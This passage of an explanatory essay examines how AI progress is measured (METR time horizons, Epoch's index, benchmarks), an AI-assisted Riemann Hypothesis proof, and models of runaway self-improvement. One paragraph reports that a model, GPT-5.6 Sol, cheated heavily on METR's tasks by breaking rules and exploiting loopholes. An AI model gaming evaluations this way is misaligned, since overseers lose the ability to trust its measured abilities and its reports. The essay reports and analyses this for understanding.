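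METR's set of test tasks has also changed. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new set, though the model was the same.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The strongest models are the most exposed to mistakes like this because they fail so few tasks that their horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling, so it hardly changes the trend over several years.

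The long-term trend holds up even with much larger measurement errors. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 5.6 months at the low end of that range and 3.5 months at the high end. The same interval makes the most recent stretch almost useless for measuring growth, because over the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 the doubling time could have been anything from six weeks to eight months. The data show that the horizon grew quickly between 2023 and 2026, but they are too imprecise to show whether growth sped up last winter.

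METR also tested what kind of curve fits this growth. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The data therefore gave no sign of growth heading for infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola would, but they end before most of the recent progress. They also can't rule out a later slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential.

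### Why the measure fails at the top

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and notes that people often guessed how long the long tasks take instead of timing someone doing them. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

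Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours under that rule, but more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

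Excluding the cheating attempts didn't help, because they included most of the evidence about some of the longest tasks. R&D World gives the result as 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The strict score is the right one for deciding whether Sol can be trusted with a job, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

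METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is slower than January's estimate of 89 days but well within the range of earlier estimates. The longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but they also make it rely more on estimated human times, since paying enough professionals to spend weeks on every task would be very expensive.

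### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index estimates capability from benchmark scores, without using human timings. No model has been tested on every benchmark, and hardly any benchmark is useful for comparing GPT-4 with today's models, because GPT-4 would fail the hardest ones and today's models get nearly full marks on the easy ones. Epoch therefore assumes that each model has a single capability number *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is an S-shaped function of *a*(*C* − *D*). A program then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Benchmarks of overlapping difficulty link old models to new ones, even if the two were never given the same test.

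The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown about 90% faster since around April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. By September 2026, its estimate for the previous two years was 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one clear speed-up followed by a fairly steady pace.

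The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic comes partly from the company's own index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But one company can speed up more than the leading edge does. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public results came from catching up with its rivals.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also gives a rule of thumb that each five-point rise on Epoch's index has gone with about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which agrees well with METR's results. This agreement is reassuring, but both measures rely mostly on tidy problems with answers software can check, so they could both be wrong in the same way.

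### How quickly models mastered the hardest tests

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25% since January. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The paper added that these gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

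Those scores already look outdated. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest mathematics benchmark Epoch had built, started in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

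AI went from almost no success on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to a near-perfect score in six months, but only under one way of running the test. The ARC Prize Foundation built the benchmark from small interactive environments, similar to video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model under two ways of running the test.

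The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the past it can see. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view over a long session. Such features matter in a game where the player has to learn the rules by trial and error and remember them.

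So more than a third of the possible score depended on software outside the model. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because each gets the same help. The 99.9% score is arguably more relevant to what AI can do when it has the tools a task needs. Comparing July's 30% with September's 99.9% would overstate two months of progress, because the harness also changed. With the harness held fixed, the score roughly doubled, which is still a large gain.

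Benchmarks can also contain errors. The 2026 correction to FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of its problems. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI coding, gives a model real bugs to fix in open-source programs and then runs tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any among the problems OpenAI didn't audit.

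The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Memorized answers make a model look better, the opposite of the effect of bad tests, so a score near the top may reflect familiarity with the particular tests as much as coding skill. Epoch now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

### There is no unit of intelligence

A percentage score on a benchmark can't go above 100%, so if two models get full marks, the test can't show whether one is far more capable than the other. Equal gains below 100% can also mean different things. Going from 0% to 5% on a set of research problems could mean that AI has begun to do something entirely new, while going from 90% to 95% could mean that it makes fewer mistakes.

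Epoch's index has no ceiling, but it also has no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between capability (*C*) and difficulty (*D*), so Epoch could add 1,000 to every capability and difficulty without changing any predicted score. Astra's 167 is about 11% more than GPT-5's 150, but this percentage is meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. On a thermometer, a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. We can usually use benchmarks to determine which of two models is better, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, the data don't support either the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" or the claim that "AI is hitting a wall".

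Time horizons measure task length, not intelligence. Hours have a real zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but that doesn't make the AI twice as intelligent. The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to a 40-hour work week for Astra, a 600-fold increase, though the tasks changed in between. On Epoch's index, the same progress is an increase of one third. Progress looks exponential on METR's time-horizon scale and close to linear on Epoch's, and neither is the true scale of intelligence.

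Wang gave no unit for "1000x smarter", and time horizons don't work as one either. Astra's time horizon is already 600 times as long as GPT-4's, but hardly anyone would call Astra 600 times smarter.

### How far the trends support claims of superintelligence

Critics of the METR chart doubt that we can learn much about ordinary work from its tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff, and that the tasks are contrived. Most of the tasks don't involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. METR agrees with much of this. Its 2-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

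A constant error of this kind would change the horizons but not their doubling time. For example, if every task really takes a person a third of the listed time, every horizon shrinks to a third. The trend would be wrong only if the error grows with time or with task length, and Naam thinks it does. From data OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmarks would predict. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon is growing far more slowly than the chart shows. These estimates depend on his adjustments for unclear instructions and broken tools. Real performance is still rising quickly, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

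Despite these faults, the trends are the best evidence available for the first two of the five claims, that AI beats the best people at some tasks and at nearly all cognitive tasks. METR and Epoch chose their methods before they knew how new models would score, so the results could have contradicted either side. A chief executive's impression can't be checked this way. The measures also fail for different reasons. Bad human timings can't explain the rise on FrontierMath, and leaked answers can't easily explain success in a game the model has to learn as it plays. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with rougher data, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

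This is strong evidence for the first claim, since few human mathematicians could get close to full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4, which covers many specialties. It is much weaker evidence for superintelligence, because that claim is about nearly every kind of thinking, and the tests mostly cover kinds that are easy to score. METR also compares AI with competent professionals new to a project, not with the best people in the world.

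METR's November results include tests of judgment, which the older tests left out. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. The known November results cover only two kinds of judgment task, and models may improve at both as quickly as they improved at mathematics, but a superintelligence should already be good at them.

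## What does the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis show?

Wang's case for superintelligence starts from the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which now looks sound. Whether his conclusion follows depends on how Claude and its human partner found the proof and how closely mathematics resembles other work.

### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get bigger. Near a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a trillion, that is about one in 28. Adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes are below any number *x*. For the first trillion numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and differs from the true count by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

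The Riemann Hypothesis limits how large this miss can get. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the question to the zeta function, which takes complex numbers, meaning numbers with two parts that correspond to points on a plane. Where the first part of *s* (its real part) is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to the rest of the plane, except for the point *s* = 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line.

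If Riemann was right, the error in the estimate for any *x* above 2,657 is less than √*x* · ln *x*/(8π), which is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion. Mathematicians had used computers to confirm that trillions of zeros lie on the line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but a single zero off the line further out would have made the hypothesis false. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

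### What Alpöge released

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a large archive of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He did not post a conventional paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, counts 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one). Alpöge also wrote that a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated this figure, but three days later he said it had been a joke.

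Alpöge's model was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov showed that a certain set of points was small by building a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each of them. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, which limits the number of points. But whether a polynomial vanishes many times over depends on its derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives in the usual sense, so Alpöge needed a substitute.

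Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a toy problem and found the setting where they might work on the real one. The approach used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, which Alpöge expected would astonish mathematicians. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

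Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this division of labour. Anthropic benefits if Claude is credited with a larger role, and its shares had started trading the day before. On the other hand, few mathematicians would give away credit for such a famous proof.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Lean is a proof assistant. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which checks that every step follows from a fixed set of axioms and logical rules, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or whether anybody understands them, so nobody had to read 17 million lines. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the checking software works.

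The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, did this within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through four criteria:

1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. A small slip in such a statement could turn a very hard problem into an easy one.
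2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** A file can use familiar words while changing a definition underneath them. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

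Using several checkers was a sensible precaution. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean let an invalid proof through. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. An invalid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would now get through only if several programs written in different languages all missed the error.

Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, according to Maier, but later results have only strengthened the case for the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line version a day later and found no errors. That version is less than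 a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary.

### What is still open

Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why. Rubinstein is writing a readable account with the help of several AI systems. Its second version was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. As of December, no journal had published a complete account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

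The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that "We haven't decided". The institute is hesitating mostly over who deserves the prize, so this is little reason to doubt the proof.

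Alpöge also claims a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians use for several statements of different strength. His code covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier points out that the name often refers to a statement about much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. Alpöge says only that he expects a further version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, to follow with more time.

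### OpenAI's results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Clay asks whether a smooth flow governed by them can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid, which Clay's official wording allows. According to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least ten million dollars.

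Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI also wrote the whole result in Lean. But in early December, researchers had less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report that Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* summarizes. Part of the criticism is that OpenAI relied on other people's earlier work more than it acknowledged, which would be unfair to those people but wouldn't make the proof wrong.

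On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. This claim needs more caution because their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* came out, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the claim by then.

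OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, released together on 6 October, vary even more. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of verified theorems. One manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, called that result "a colossal shock" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, and said it combines many ideas that people had already toyed with. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of OpenAI's claimed results are correct.

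### Does the proof show that intelligence is no longer the obstacle?

Wang's claim is that the remaining gaps are "no longer intelligence" but know-how, plumbing and experimentation. The difficulty of the problem is a good reason to take him seriously. In October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof. People had also named this problem in advance as a test for advanced AI, so it's hard to object that the companies picked a famous problem that happened to suit machines. (A mathematician named Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a separate, human proof, but he says it is far from ready.)

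The gains are also broad, at least within mathematics. OpenAI's first solution to a fairly well-known open problem came only six months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Riemann proof draws on so many parts of number theory that few people could master them all.

But mathematics, unlike most work, has an easy and exact way to check an answer. If an AI finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts give it a better than 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and a perfect checker will pick that proof out. If the checker is instead a reviewer who approves every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones, the same 5,000 attempts yield about five correct answers and 50 wrong ones that look just as good. The AI is as intelligent as before, but about ten out of every eleven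 approved answers are wrong.

Checking matters even more in a long argument. If each of Alpöge's 819,000 theorems and lemmas were necessary and had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, the proof would have about a 1-in-3,600 chance of being right. Lean catches such errors as they happen, so an AI can build on earlier steps without inheriting their mistakes.

AI has also greatly reduced the work of writing proofs in a form that Lean can check. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 working hours. He guesses that a research page takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, and the comparison is between labour and clock time, but the saving would be very large even if his estimate were ten times too high. Policies are harder to check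 than proofs, since a government may never find out whether a different policy would have worked better.

Wang could reply that slow checking is what he means by "experimentation". He would be partly right, since waiting for patients to respond to a drug is a delay, not a failure of intelligence. But someone has to choose which of 5,000 possible drugs to test. Choosing well before seeing the results is a large part of what we mean by intelligence, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that AI is still weak at it. The proof is some evidence of this skill, because there are far too many possible proofs to search blindly, so Claude must have had a good sense of which routes were promising. But it was working in a field where it could test its guesses constantly.

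The precedent Wang cites, AI's progress from competition mathematics to coding and cybersecurity, fits this narrower reading. In both of the later fields, a computer can often check immediately whether a program passes its tests or a break-in succeeds. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including some of the work of improving AI. His prediction is easier to defend than Wang's claim about every field.

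The mathematician Klainerman makes a different objection in an October essay, written before the Riemann proof. He argues that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. An AI that could do only what Abel did would still lack something important. We don't yet know whether the Riemann proof is more like Abel's work or Galois's. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and the chain of theta lifts may turn out to be one.

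A person also chose this problem and the approach to it. Claude first tried the Riemann Hypothesis in the summer, when Jarred Sumner of Anthropic gave it the problem. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that it tried more than 600 approaches and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. In the autumn it succeeded with Alpöge, a specialist who had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student. This suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered a lot, but the two attempts may have differed in other ways. Claude may have improved in between, and the timeline in Alpöge's note starts with a result that OpenAI announced in October, after the first attempt. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents seem to have needed less help. Port writes that mathematicians coordinated that work but didn't use their expertise to shape its content.

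The proof most clearly supports the first of the five claims, that AI beats the best people at some tasks. A person and an AI share the credit, but if Alpöge's account is right, Claude supplied steps that no mathematician had found in 167 years. The proof also gives some support to the second claim, superintelligence, because it undercuts the old argument that AI can't do deep and original reasoning. It doesn't show that AI can reason as well where nobody can check the answer. It is relevant to the third claim, self-improvement, only to the extent that AI research can be checked like mathematics, and testing a training run is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof. The proof is no evidence for the fourth or fifth claim, since proving a theorem about primes gives an AI no power over the world.

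## Under what conditions would self-improving AI run away?

Claim 3, that AI improves itself at a rising pace without people, is still mostly theory. Good proposed the idea in 1965, the philosopher David Chalmers restated it more carefully in 2010, and economists have since turned it into equations. The equations can produce a runaway, steady growth or a gradual slowdown, depending on a few quantities. Nobody has measured the most important ones well.

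### Good's argument and Chalmers's

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's argument, which has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

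Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1, its successor adds 1/2, the next adds 1/4, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, but capability never reaches 2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds, because ideas may become harder to find and some part of the process may not speed up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an AI that is better in general may not be better at whatever is holding research back, and that more research may not produce a better AI.

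Chalmers filled part of this gap. He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one smarter than the smartest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

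Each line of the argument applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument could be sound even if everyone who announced the singularity in 2026 is wrong.

Chalmers defended premise 2 by arguing that people will probably build AI with a method they can extend, for instance by adding chips. Premise 3 needs a further assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% smarter than its designer can always build one that is 10% smarter again, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 50 rounds. The thesis is false in the example where the gains halve each time, and Chalmers recognized that diminishing returns could make it false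 in reality too.

### One equation with three outcomes

Most models of the loop put the strength of the feedback into a single exponent:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, *k* sets the initial pace, and doubling *A* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*r*. Von Foerster's population curve was an equation of this kind with an exponent of 2.01. Starting from *A* = 1, the solution for any *r* other than 1 is:

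*A*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *r*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

With *k* = 0.5 a year, small differences in *r* lead to very different results:

| Year | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

With *r* = 0.8, the growth rate falls by half over the ten years, but the AI still becomes 32 times as capable. So it's a bit misleading to say, as economists often do, that the loop "fizzles out" when *r* is below 1.

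### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that most recent work on AI borrows. In it, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *λ* captures the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

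With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive *β*, growth slows down. Now suppose AIs do all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. So *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). This gives:

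*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ* and the harder problems divide it by 2^*β*. Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5 give the runaway column in the table, and swapping the two values gives the slowest column.

Ord points out that this models a labour explosion, since the AIs become more numerous without becoming smarter. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But a large number of weak researchers may achieve very little. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

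### What the estimates say

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, compared the growth of software efficiency with the number of research papers in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They report the ratio *λ*/*β*, which has the same threshold as *r* because it exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, so a runaway seems more likely than not once AI does all the research. But the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and the intervals for the other two fields include values below 1.

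*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, works out what these numbers would mean. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so *r* is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

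With the same figures, the equation reaches the singularity at 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. This strongly suggests that the equation is being applied beyond the range where it holds, and Chan and colleagues say it must break down before the singularity.

The average *λ* is also suspicious because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, even though *λ* is supposed to capture the waste in parallel work. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

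With *λ* = 1.40, a large jump in the workforce gives an implausible result. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress about 400,000 times as fast overnight. But Ho and Whitfill note that researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

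The two made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power, without counting papers. Their inputs give a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The estimate relies on a guess about how the company divides its research budget, and it leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from outside.

In 2026, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, and three economists studied what happens if AI speeds up chip research as well as software. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that an explosion is possible even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation spreads through the rest quickly enough. This result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

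### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better every second and used each gain immediately. In practice, developers train a model, use it to help with research, and put the results into the next model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term biologists use for population growth and physicists use for nuclear chain reactions.

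It makes a big difference whether improvement is continuous or comes in rounds. With *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting value of 1, the equation for continuous improvement reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds *A*² to *A*, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and then to about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of years because each round adds a finite amount.

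A true singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound over the rounds.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time has no limit, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. But if round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, so there is a singularity even if round *n* adds just 1/*n* to capability.

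Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. If AIs take over the work behind this trend, doubling the speed of computers also doubles the speed of the researchers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point computers in the model become infinitely fast.

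Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take at least that long, so this limit is plausible. The first four doublings happen as before and make computers 16 times as fast after 3 years and 9 months. At year four, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, they are 32 times as fast. Speed then doubles every three months, or 16-fold each year, and reaches 512 times its starting value at year five and more than 500 million times at year ten. There is no singularity, but that would hardly reassure people living through such rapid growth.

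Ord thinks that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of making chips takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software adds so little to its research ability that the gains would probably run out soon. Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to start with faster-than-exponential growth while AI shortens the generations, settle into a steep exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

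So growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would multiply by about 310 in a year but stay finite however long the pattern continued. Many people who saw only the first three months would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Continuous equations also allow this kind of growth, for example if the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred that form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

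People disagree about intelligence explosions partly because they define the term differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capability reaching infinity in a finite time, which is very unlikely according to Ord's theorem. Chan and colleagues use it to mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which the theorem does not rule out. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

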